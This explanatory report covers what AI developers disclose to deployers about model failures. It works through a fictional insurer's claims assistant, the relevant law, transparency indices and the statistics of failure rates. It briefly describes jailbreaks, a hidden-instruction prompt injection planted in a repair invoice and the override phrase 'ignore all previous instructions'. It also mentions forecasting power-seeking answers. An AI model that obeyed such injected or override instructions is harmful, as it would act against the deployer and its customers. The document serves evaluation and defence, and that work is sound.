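# What an AI model developer can truthfully tell deployers about the failures they will face

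## Background: who builds, who deploys and what can fail

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on a broad range of data, that can be used in many different products, from customer-service chatbots to programs that sort invoices. Most companies that run such products rent access to a model that another organisation trained. They do this through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to the model and receive its replies. They depend on the organisation that trained the model for much of what they know about how it fails.

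That organisation is the developer. The deployer builds the model into a product or service, and the end user is the person who uses it, often without knowing whose model it runs on. The example deployer here is a fictional car and home insurer that wants to build a claims assistant on a developer's API. Customers will ask the assistant whether their policy covers a burst pipe, upload photographs and repair invoices, and check on their claims. The assistant can search the insurer's policy wordings, look up a claim and open a new one. It cannot pay claims, because a human claims handler decides whether to pay.

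Official documents use different names for these roles. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, calls a customer of the API, here the insurer, a "developer". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a similar document, calls that customer an "operator". The EU's AI Act, whose definitions are in the European Commission's *Article 3*, uses "operator" to cover providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others, and calls a company that integrates a model into its own AI system a "downstream provider". The insurer would fit that description, and it would also be a "deployer" under the Act once it runs the assistant under its own authority.

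| Role | OpenAI (2025) | Anthropic | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model and offers it to others | the company itself | the company itself | provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Builds and runs the claims assistant | developer | operator | downstream provider and deployer |
| Asks the assistant about a claim | user | user | no separate term in Article 3 |

Developers leave deployers a good deal of control. Anthropic lets operators loosen some of the model's default behaviours and restrict others, within its usage policies, and operators who accept those policies take on responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms. OpenAI's 2025 scheme ranked instructions by authority, with the company's own rules first, then the API customer's, then the end user's. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its guidance around five values, a change it announced in *An updated Model Spec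 for more capable and beneficial AI*. The division of labour appears similar. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets boundaries, API customers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work under both sets of constraints. Two deployers can therefore get quite different behaviour from one model by design.

### The model and the system around it

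The insurer's customers talk to an AI system, which includes more than a model. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that the distinction between models and systems was poorly defined. They propose defining a model narrowly, as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. Under their proposal, a system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other parts.

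The claims assistant has several such parts. The insurer writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that precede every conversation, such as a rule never to promise payment. A search program finds relevant passages in the policy wordings and adds them to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Filters check the model's input or output. Settings such as temperature control how randomly the model chooses each next word.

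A model uses tools in a loop. A message at the start lists the programs the model may call. To call one, the model writes a message addressed to that program. The application runs the program and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. People often call an assistant with such tools an "agent". The European Commission considers that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system.

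Sun and colleagues' proposed definition of a model excludes the system prompt, the policy database and the temperature setting. Filters are a borderline case, since some follow fixed rules and others have trained parameters of their own. Fine-tuning, which means further training on the deployer's examples, changes the model itself. This is true even of the light version, which attaches a small add-on of trained parameters to an unchanged base, so an insurer that fine-tunes is no longer running quite the model that the developer tested.

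The boundary matters because a failure rate applies to the configuration that was tested, and product names do not identify that configuration. Sun and colleagues point out that companies often sell a bundle of model, filters and system prompt and call the whole thing "a model". The titles of the accompanying documents are inconsistent too. A system card is usually the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, limits and safeguards. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind kept the title "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro and described product-level safety filtering in it. The insurer needs to know which of the tested safeguards come with the API.

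A deployer cannot always see every instruction the model receives. OpenAI's 2025 specification allowed the company to insert its own system messages into an API customer's conversations, and the customer might not know they existed.

Failures can also start with the deployer. Sun and colleagues warn that a model may pass rigorous safety assessments and still not behave as intended once someone builds it into a larger system. They cite the case of AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot app. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted its two developers of producing obscene material. The court faulted the app's makers rather than the underlying model because components of the app had drawn out the behaviour.

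### What can fail

A failure mode is a recognisable kind of wrong or harmful behaviour. In a jailbreak, a user finds an input that gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a weapon. The insurer will worry about that, but a related failure is closer to its business. Its system prompt forbids promises of payment, and an angry customer may try to argue the assistant out of that rule. OpenAI's 2025 specification includes a similar case, in which a student tells a model acting as a maths tutor to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem, and the model is meant to keep coaching. A jailbreak rate measured on requests for dangerous information does not show how well the payment rule would hold, because that rule exists only in the insurer's prompt.

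In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in material the model reads. For example, a repair invoice might contain white text on a white page telling the assistant to open a second claim. Anthropic wants its model to treat instructions inside documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not commands, and OpenAI's 2025 specification gave such text no authority by default. The attack succeeds when the model follows the instructions anyway. The attacker may be an outsider, such as a dishonest garage, or the customer who uploaded the invoice. The damage depends heavily on which tools the assistant can use.

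A hallucination is a statement that the model makes up and presents as fact. Graders can judge a statement against general knowledge or against a specific source, such as an insurance policy, and the two standards can disagree. For example, a customer asks an insurer's assistant about flood cover, and it replies that claims must arrive within 30 days. That may be true of many insurers but have no basis in this customer's policy. A grader using general knowledge might pass the answer, but a grader using the policy wording, which is the standard the insurer cares about, would fail it.

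Calibration is the match between how confident a model claims to be and how often it is right. Among all the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with confidence *p*, the share of correct answers is *p*:

P(correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*

If the assistant attaches "90% sure" to 100 answers and 70 of them are right, it is overconfident. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence on every answer is perfectly calibrated. But the insurer can't use that confidence to pick out likely errors, because it is the same for every answer. To decide which questions to send to a person, the insurer also needs the confidence to be lower on answers that are more often wrong.

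Some failures appear only in certain contexts. An assistant may answer well in English but badly in Polish, or follow its instructions for ten messages but stop following them by the fortieth. It may read a short policy correctly but miss an exclusion on page 60 of a long one. Any of the other failures can also depend on context, and testing will not reveal them unless it includes that context.

### What an evaluation consists of

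Every reported failure rate comes from an evaluation with four parts: a set of inputs, a configuration, a grader and a rule for turning the grader's verdicts into a number. OpenAI's alignment blog describes a small example, in which OpenAI assembled 596 prompts to check whether models follow 225 points of its specification. Each prompt is a short conversation with a rubric, a written statement of what counts as compliance.

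The configuration is everything apart from the test item that shapes the response, including the model version, the system prompt, the tools, the temperature, and the amount of reasoning the model may do before it answers. The most detailed recent guidance on these choices is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to record all these settings and keep full logs, because a summary score is not enough to interpret or repeat a test. It covers capability tests and leaves adversarial testing to other documents, but attack tests have the same basic parts.

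Graders may be people, simple programs or other language models. A language model is cheap and can grade thousands of responses. The Network recommends checking its grades against human judgement on a representative sample. As the flood example showed, the grader's instructions matter as much as its skill.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 200 insurance questions five times each, and the grader finds an invented policy term in 30 of the 1,000 responses. The failure rate is then 3%, give or take sampling error.

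An attack success rate can vary greatly with the choice of denominator. Suppose the evaluator prepares 100 invoices with hidden instructions and tries each one ten times, and 30 of the invoices succeed exactly once. The attack success rate is 3% of attempts, or 30% of invoices. The second figure is more relevant to an insurer whose attackers can upload the same invoice repeatedly.

Evaluators also test for different purposes. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do will revise the prompts between runs, partly to reduce refusals. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers this legitimate if the evaluator documents each change. For a customer-facing product, it recommends prompts, interactions and tasks that approximate real use. The concern is external validity, the extent to which test results hold in the real world. A result from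 a test of the model's upper limit may be sound and still give the insurer little information about how the model will perform in everyday use.

### Who knows what

The developer has the model, along with earlier versions and internal tests that no outsider sees. It employs people whose job is to attack models. If it runs a popular chat product, it also has enough real conversations that it can notice a failure that occurs in one of every 100,000.

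The insurer knows who its customers are, which languages they write in, and that many of them are upset when they make contact. It also has the policy wordings, with their odd exclusions, and knows what each tool can change in its claims database. The developer can see little of this. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that a model used through the API cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from the API customer, or how its output relates to what that user sees. The same incorrect sentence about flood cover might go straight to a homeowner, or to a claims handler who would catch the mistake.

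The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The developer holds much of the evidence on probability, at least under its own test conditions, and the insurer holds most of the evidence on severity, so neither can calculate the risk alone. Suppose the assistant gives 20,000 answers a month and 1% are wrong. If those 200 errors concern office hours, customers will make some wasted phone calls, but if they concern flood cover, some customers will hire builders because the assistant wrongly told them they were covered. Even the 1% is uncertain, because it depends on how often customers ask the kind of question the model gets wrong, which can only be measured from the insurer's own traffic.

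### What the insurer would ask

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that the US standards agency issued in January 2026, names procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the people who use evaluation reports. It also cautions that automated benchmark tests, which run a fixed set of inputs under a scoring rule, cannot meet every evaluation objective. Before launch, the insurer's own list of questions for the developer might run as follows:

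- How often can a determined customer get the assistant to break a rule, and does the answer cover rules in our system prompt as well as yours?
- If an uploaded invoice contains hidden instructions, how often will the model act on them when it has tools like ours? How many tries did your testers allow themselves?
- With the right policy wording in front of it, how often does the model state a term that is not there?
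- When the model says it is sure, how often is it right, and can we use its confidence to decide which questions go to a person?
- Which filters and system prompts were switched on during your tests, and do we get them through the API?
- Who or what did the grading, and what counted as a failure?
- Do the figures still hold in Polish, in a conversation of 40 messages, or after we fine-tune?
- How closely did the test inputs resemble real conversations, and could the model tell that it was under test?
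- If you update the model in March, which of these answers expire?

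## What developers disclose and what the law requires

The insurer can look for answers to these questions in several places. A developer publishes a system card when it releases a model. Its API documentation explains how to connect the model to an application and may recommend protections against attack. A change log lists updates. The contract, which for most customers is a set of standard terms, covers what the customer may do with the model and who bears the loss when something goes wrong. Customers who spend enough may also get private briefings from the developer's staff.

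*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they make public about their main models. All 13 published terms of use and a change log, but at least six published no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, which makes it harder for a customer to be sure which model it is running. Terms of use set out how liability passes between developer, deployer and user, which Wan and colleagues point out helps a developer defend itself in court. The insurer has good reason to read these terms carefully, but they are unlikely to include a hallucination rate.

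Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes model providers as increasingly sharing information in private, and adds that recent laws and voluntary commitments encourage this. A developer can be franker in a private briefing than in a public document, and the briefing may be the insurer's only chance to ask about tools like its own. However, the insurer can't easily compare the briefing with what a rival developer would have said, and outside researchers can't check it.

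### The EU's duty to inform downstream providers

The EU's AI Act requires developers to give customers some information, whether or not those customers have any bargaining power. The developer of a general-purpose model must write documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems, and must keep it up to date (paragraph 1(b) of the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the Act's text as of July 2026). The documentation must give those companies a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. It must also contain at least the items in Annex XII. A Commission FAQ adds that developers must offer this documentation proactively.

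The European Commission's *Annex XII* has eleven items. The right-hand column gives what each could tell the insurer.

| Annex XII item | Use to the insurer |
|---|---|
| 1(a) Intended tasks, and the kinds of system the model can go into | Whether claims handling is an intended use |
| 1(b) Acceptable use policies | Which uses the developer forbids |
| 1(c) Release date and methods of distribution | How old the model is and where to get it |
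| 1(d) How the model interacts with outside hardware or software | How the claims database could connect to it |
| 1(e) Versions of relevant software | Compatibility |
| 1(f) Architecture and number of parameters | Little, for a customer renting access |
| 1(g) Type and format of inputs and outputs | Whether it accepts photographs of damage |
| 1(h) Licence | Legal terms |
| 2(a) Technical means of integration, such as instructions and tools | How to build the assistant |
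| 2(b) Type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Whether a long policy fits into one request |
| 2(c) Data used for training, testing and validation: type, origin and curation | Possible gaps, such as a shortage of Polish text |

Nearly all of this describes the model and how to connect it. The insurer would learn that a 90-page policy fits into a single request, but not how often the model overlooks an exclusion on page 60. Item 2(c) comes closest to a test result, but it covers the data used in testing, not the scores. Paragraph 1(a) of the same article requires developers to record their evaluation results, but that record is for the AI Office, which supervises these models for the EU, and for national authorities, who can see it on request.

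A developer that supplied only the eleven items would probably fall short of the Act, because the list is expressly a minimum and the Act separately requires a "good understanding". A customer could hardly understand a model's limitations from a document that mentions none. The Commission's FAQ gives some support to a narrower reading, because it describes the downstream documentation by listing the Annex's items and never mentions failures or test results. But the Commission's guidance on these duties is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. For now the insurer has a good argument for asking for failure rates, but the Annex does not list them.

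The Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, gives downstream providers a better way to ask for information. Its model documentation form marks which entries go to downstream providers and which only authorities may request. The entries for downstream providers largely follow Annex XII, but signatories also commit to answering, normally within 14 days, requests for further information that a downstream provider needs for a good understanding of the model. By late 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had signed the whole code. xAI had signed part of it, and Meta had not signed.

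The EU duty lets developers withhold trade secrets and confidential business information, and Article 53 does not require them to tell the deployer when they have done so. The duty also does not apply to a model released under a free and open-source licence if the developer publishes the weights (the trained parameters), the architecture and information on usage. This exemption does not cover the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. So an insurer that downloads a small open model has to rely on its own tests and on what the developer chose to publish.

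The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. But developers have until August 2027 to document models already on the market when the duty began.

Fine-tuning a model rarely changes anyone's legal obligations. In the Commission's view, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Even then, it has to document only its own changes. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand old claims letters will fall far below that threshold. No one is required to tell it how the fine-tuned version fails, so it will have to find out for itself.

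### Colorado and California

Colorado has a law that asks more directly about failure. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), the governor signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace an earlier act on discrimination by AI. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that processes personal data and whose output materially influences a "consequential decision" about someone, in fields such as employment, lending and insurance. From 1 January 2027, a developer of such technology must give each deployer:

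- a general statement of intended uses, and of known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data used in training, as far as the developer knows them
- known limitations, including known risks and the circumstances in which nobody should use the technology
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review
- the information that the deployer needs in order to explain adverse decisions to consumers.

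Developers must also send notice of material updates. The item on known limitations matters most to the insurer because nothing in Annex XII matches it. But it covers only limitations the developer knows about, and the section does not require developers to test for any. A developer that has never tried its model in Polish therefore has no known limitation in Polish to report. The section also doesn't require failure rates, so a sentence warning that the model "may produce inaccurate information" might be enough.

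Colorado also handles withheld information better than the EU does, because it requires a developer that withholds information to notify the deployer. This requirement appears in the item about explaining decisions to consumers, so it may not cover information withheld under the other items. Still, an insurer that knows something is missing can ask about it or choose another supplier.

The claims assistant, as the insurer has designed it, would probably fall outside the Colorado law. The law counts coverage and claims adjudication as consequential decisions, but a human handler makes those decisions here. The law also excludes customer service triage, along with tools that answer questions in ordinary language, as long as no one markets or configures the tool for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use.

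If the insurer later has the assistant recommend which claims to reject, the assistant would very likely be covered, and the insurer would owe notices to its customers. The model's developer might still owe the insurer nothing. Its duties depend on someone having marketed, configured, contracted or licensed the technology for such decisions, and the law exempts the maker of a component that becomes part of a covered system without the maker's actual knowledge. A developer that sells general-purpose access to anyone, under a policy that forbids this use, has a strong case that the duties don't apply to it. An insurer that wants the documentation should therefore write the intended use into the contract.

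The replaced act would have required more disclosure from developers. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that it required developers to report known discrimination risks to deployers and the attorney general within 90 days of discovering them, and to keep a public inventory of use cases.

The details of the new law were still changing in late 2026. Byte Back (2026) reported that the draft rules from August specify what the developer's documentation must include on each topic. The state published a revised draft on 6 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the draft kept the January start date. Crenshaw also objected that it offered companies only a promise that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional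 violations" while they adjusted. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave the deadline as 1 January.

Enforcement may start later than that. LawFuel reported in June that a court had stayed enforcement of both the new law and the old one, in a case involving the AI company xAI. The stay lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI will not file that request until the state has finished its rules.

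California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new model, covering its supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the act defines by events such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Invented policy terms fall well below that threshold, so the summaries don't have to cover them. The insurer can read the reports and summaries without signing anything, and can check the list of languages to see whether the developer claims to support Polish.

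### What companies publish

None of these laws requires developers to give customers a failure rate for ordinary use, so most of what deployers know comes from voluntary disclosure. The Transparency Index is the most systematic record of these disclosures. Wan and colleagues assessed 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company evaluates its model's risks before release and publishes the results at the same time. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores.

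The mean score was 40.69 out of 100, against 58 the year before. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and reworked the remaining 36, often to make them stricter. The drop therefore doesn't show that the industry became much more secretive in a year.

The group of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were included for the first time, and all scored 32 or less. Without them the 2025 mean would be about 49. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) states that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%. This drop probably lowered scores too, because in 2024 companies had used their reports to disclose information that had not been public.

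Some of the decline is real, though the 17-point drop doesn't measure how much less deployers can find out. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report and that Google was significantly late with the model card for Gemini 2.5. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they once shared.

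The individual indicators are more useful to the insurer than the total. These are the ones closest to its questions:

| What the company made public | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 |
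| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| How far its training data overlaps with its capability tests | 0 |

The four companies that published risk results at release were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. The last row matters because a model may score better on test questions it has already seen than on new ones.

Earlier editions scored limitations separately, but in the 2025 edition Wan and colleagues merged limitations and trustworthiness into a single category called "risks", where the average company met 32% of the indicators. The merged score does not distinguish a company that reports on biological weapons from one that reports on invented facts, and the insurer mostly cares about invented facts.

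Companies did far better on "downstream mitigations", averaging 75%. This category includes recommended defences against attacks and guidance on responsible use. So a deployer can usually find advice on protecting its product, but much less often finds evidence of how well the developer's own safeguards work.

The average for usage data, meaning how much people use a model and for what, was only 25%. Some developers don't have this information. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, told the researchers that they lack key information from deployers about how customers use their models. Such a developer can't tell the insurer how the model behaves on other insurers' traffic, even if it wants to.

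The index is a limited guide for buyers. It covers only public information, so a company gets no credit for briefing its customers thoroughly in private. It also scores only whether a company disclosed something, so a published risk test earns the point even if the test was poor. The models it covers, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, are now well out of date.

### Why developers hold information back

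Legal exposure is one likely reason that 12 companies published capability results but only four reported risks. Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing capability results helps sell a model, while reporting risks could make lawsuits from harmed customers more likely. They did not test this explanation.

Trade secrecy is a reasonable ground for withholding a model's architecture or the make-up of its training data, because a rival could learn from them. It is a weak ground for withholding error rates. Knowing that a model invents a policy term in 3% of answers would probably help a rival only in its sales pitch. From the insurer's point of view, Annex XII has this backwards, since it requires developers to disclose the parameter count but not the error rate. Google and OpenAI were among six companies that earned no points for disclosing basic information about the model, such as its size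 and architecture.

Developers also have security reasons for withholding information, and these are strongest for attacks that still work. But security does not justify withholding everything. Anthropic and Google both cited it for withholding information on some indicators, yet both disclosed enough about how they protect their model weights from theft to earn the point for that indicator.

But customers can push developers to disclose more. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues think business buyers demand more because they take on the model's risks when they build it into a product. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the scores without asking any buyers. The group is also very small, and one of its four companies, Amazon, scored only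 39. One company that declined to take part argued that this kind of transparency is not appropriate for firms that focus on enterprise customers.

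## What a test result supports: sample size, input mix and graders

Suppose a developer tells the insurer that it asked the model 1,000 insurance questions and the model never invented a policy term. The insurer expects 100,000 conversations over the next few months. It can use the test result to work out how high the failure rate could still be, but it can't conclude that all of those conversations will be free of invented terms.

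### When a test finds no failures

Let *p* be the model's true failure rate, and suppose that each of *n* tests is an independent draw from the same mix of inputs. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that all of them pass is

P(no failures in *n* tests) = (1 − *p*)^*n*

The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound is

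*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. For 1,000 clean tests the bound is 0.3%, so the developer's result is consistent with up to about 300 failures in the insurer's 100,000 conversations. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean tests.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom were then claiming no deaths or complications in their series of operations. The rule is a good approximation for more than about 30 cases.

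The figure of 300 is an upper bound, and the actual number of wrong answers could be far lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such a bound as an estimate in later calculations can backfire. An insurer that hired staff to correct 300 wrong answers might need almost none of them. They recommend using whatever else is known, which here might include the failure rate of the model's previous version.

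The rule also holds only if the tests are independent. If the developer asked 200 questions five times each, and the model tends to answer a given question the same way every time, the 1,000 tests provide little more information than 200 would. The bound could then be as high as 1.5%, or 1,500 failures in 100,000 conversations.

A grader that misses failures also weakens the result. If it catches only half of the invented terms, the bound doubles to 0.6%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, suggests that when a study reports zero events, reviewers ask how thorough its detection methods were, how many patients it included and how long it followed them.

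### When a test finds some failures

The earlier example had 30 invented terms in 1,000 answers, a rate of 3%. If the tests were independent, the 95% interval runs from roughly 2% to 4%. But if the model failed on the same six questions all five times, the evidence is closer to six failures in 200, and the interval widens to roughly 1% to 6%.

The right interval also depends on what the developer wants to claim. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set of questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the larger population of similar questions). By asking the same 200 questions many more times, the developer can measure the model's failure rate on those questions almost exactly, but can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having picked those 200 and not others. The insurer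 needs the generalized figure, because its customers will ask their own questions.

Many published results come with no interval. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### The mix of inputs

An overall failure rate is an average over kinds of input, weighted by how common each kind is. If kind *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of the inputs, and the model fails on a share *r*ₖ of that kind, then

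overall failure rate = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … 

Say the model fails on 0.1% of simple requests, such as checking the status of a claim, and on 4.1% of complex ones, such as working out whether an exclusion applies. The overall rate then depends heavily on the mix:

| Simple / complex | Calculation | Overall rate | Failures in 20,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 4.1% | 0.5% | 100 |
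| 30% / 70% | 0.3 × 0.1% + 0.7 × 4.1% | 2.9% | 580 |

A developer whose test had the 90/10 mix could truthfully report a 0.5% failure rate, but an insurer whose customers mostly ask about exclusions would see nearly six times that rate from the same model.

If the developer publishes a failure rate for each kind of input, the insurer can do this calculation, called reweighting, with weights from its own conversations. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives the conditions under which reweighting is valid. For the insurer, the failure rate for each kind of input must be the same in the test as in the product, and the test must have covered every kind customers send.

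The condition about rates within each kind is easy to violate without noticing. The developer's "complex" questions might come with a two-page document, while the insurer's come with a 90-page policy. Both are labelled "complex", but the 4.1% may not apply to the insurer's questions. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) notes that in surveys that use simulated consumers, reweighted results stay biased when the two populations respond differently to the same kind of input. Finer categories can help only if they track whatever causes the failures.

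Reweighting can't estimate the failure rate on inputs that no one tested. Suppose 5% of the insurer's customer conversations are in Polish and the developer tested only English. If the other 95% fail at a rate of 2.9%, they contribute about 2.8 percentage points to the overall rate. The Polish conversations could add 0 to 5 points, so the overall rate is between 2.8% and 7.8%, and only a test in Polish can narrow that range.

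Even when reweighting is valid, it can magnify sampling error. In a test of 1,000 requests, 90% simple and 10% complex, only 100 would be complex. Four failures among those 100 are compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 10%. For an insurer with 70% complex requests, the overall rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 7%. The insurer should ask for the failure rate on each kind of request and how many of each kind the developer tested.

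Published benchmarks often don't provide categories or weights that match anyone's real traffic. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is readily available, and another 27.0% relied on it partly. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About half (53.4%) presented evidence that they measured what they were supposed to measure. The review covered conference papers up to 2024 and may have missed tests that developers build for internal use. Its percentages are approximate because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately.

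### Forecasting failures too rare to show up

Few developers can run 300,000 tests for every failure they worry about, but they can learn more from each test than whether the model passed or failed. Because a model's output is partly random, the same question might get a safe answer 999 times and a harmful one on the thousandth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the term "elicitation probability" for the probability that a particular query produces a particular behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of one in a thousand will nearly always pass a single test, but it is much more worrying than a query at one in a billion. Developers can tell the two apart by sampling each query repeatedly.

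Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast the riskiest query in a much larger deployment:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each query in the test.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.
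4. Extend the line to the point where the share is 1/*n*, for a deployment of *n* queries.
5. Convert that score back to a probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)). This is the forecast for the riskiest of the *n* queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs such as the worst flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel, for which the relationship in step 3 is approximately linear.

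Suppose a test of 1,000 queries shows that the riskiest 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities of at least one in 10,000. If −ln *p* keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the forecast probability is about one in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about one in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000, far higher than for any query in the test.

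The method can also forecast the chance that at least one of *n* queries produces the behaviour when each gets a single response:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

This can be high even when every query looks safe. With 100,000 queries at one in 100,000 each, it is 63%.

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and tested versions of Claude from 2024 on those queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% were. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and theirs were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. A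 factor of ten is still a wide margin, since the true rate could be one in 100 when the forecast is one in 1,000.

Another experiment is closer to a deployer's situation. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts that set the model up as an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine. They forecast the probability that the model would choose a power-seeking or similarly misaligned answer under the worst of those prompts. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The questions were synthetic and multiple-choice, so the result may not carry over to open-ended conversation.

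The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so it doesn't solve the insurer's Polish problem or cover attackers who change their approach in response to the model. Jones and colleagues tested it on deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. The forecast can also change noticeably from one test set to another, because each line is fitted to only ten points.

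The number of model calls needed also limits testing, since sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions takes 100,000 calls. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes that probability as a proxy and tries to replace it with estimates of the probability of any harmful output that take less compute. In a smaller experiment where Jones and colleagues did sample answers, their forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest query would produce the behaviour more than half the time. Replaying real traffic, as OpenAI does in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), estimates failure rates more directly, but it is less precise for very rare events, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*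 (2026) points out.

### How much depends on the grader

All these calculations take the grader's verdicts as correct. Suppose a model truly fails on 1% of answers, and the grader flags 90% of the failures but also 2% of the good answers. It will report a failure rate of about 2.9%, and most of the answers it flags will be fine. In general, if *s* is the share of failures the grader catches and *f* is the share of good answers it wrongly flags,

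measured rate = *s* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

An evaluator who knows *s* and *f* can calculate the true rate from the observed one. Checking a sample of the grades against human judgement would supply both numbers, but they may not hold for the next model. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that a new model can answer the same prompts in a different style, which can change how the grader errs. In that case, it advises recalibrating the grader or making no claim about the absolute level.

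Graders can also disagree about what counts as a failure. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five benchmarks that measure whether models comply with harmful requests. All five draw their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers. Each has a set of prompts and a scorer, which consists of a grading model, its instructions and a scale. The researchers ran every prompt set with every scorer, 25 combinations in all, on 13 open models. They gave the same responses to all five scorers, so any difference between scorers on a prompt set came from the scoring.

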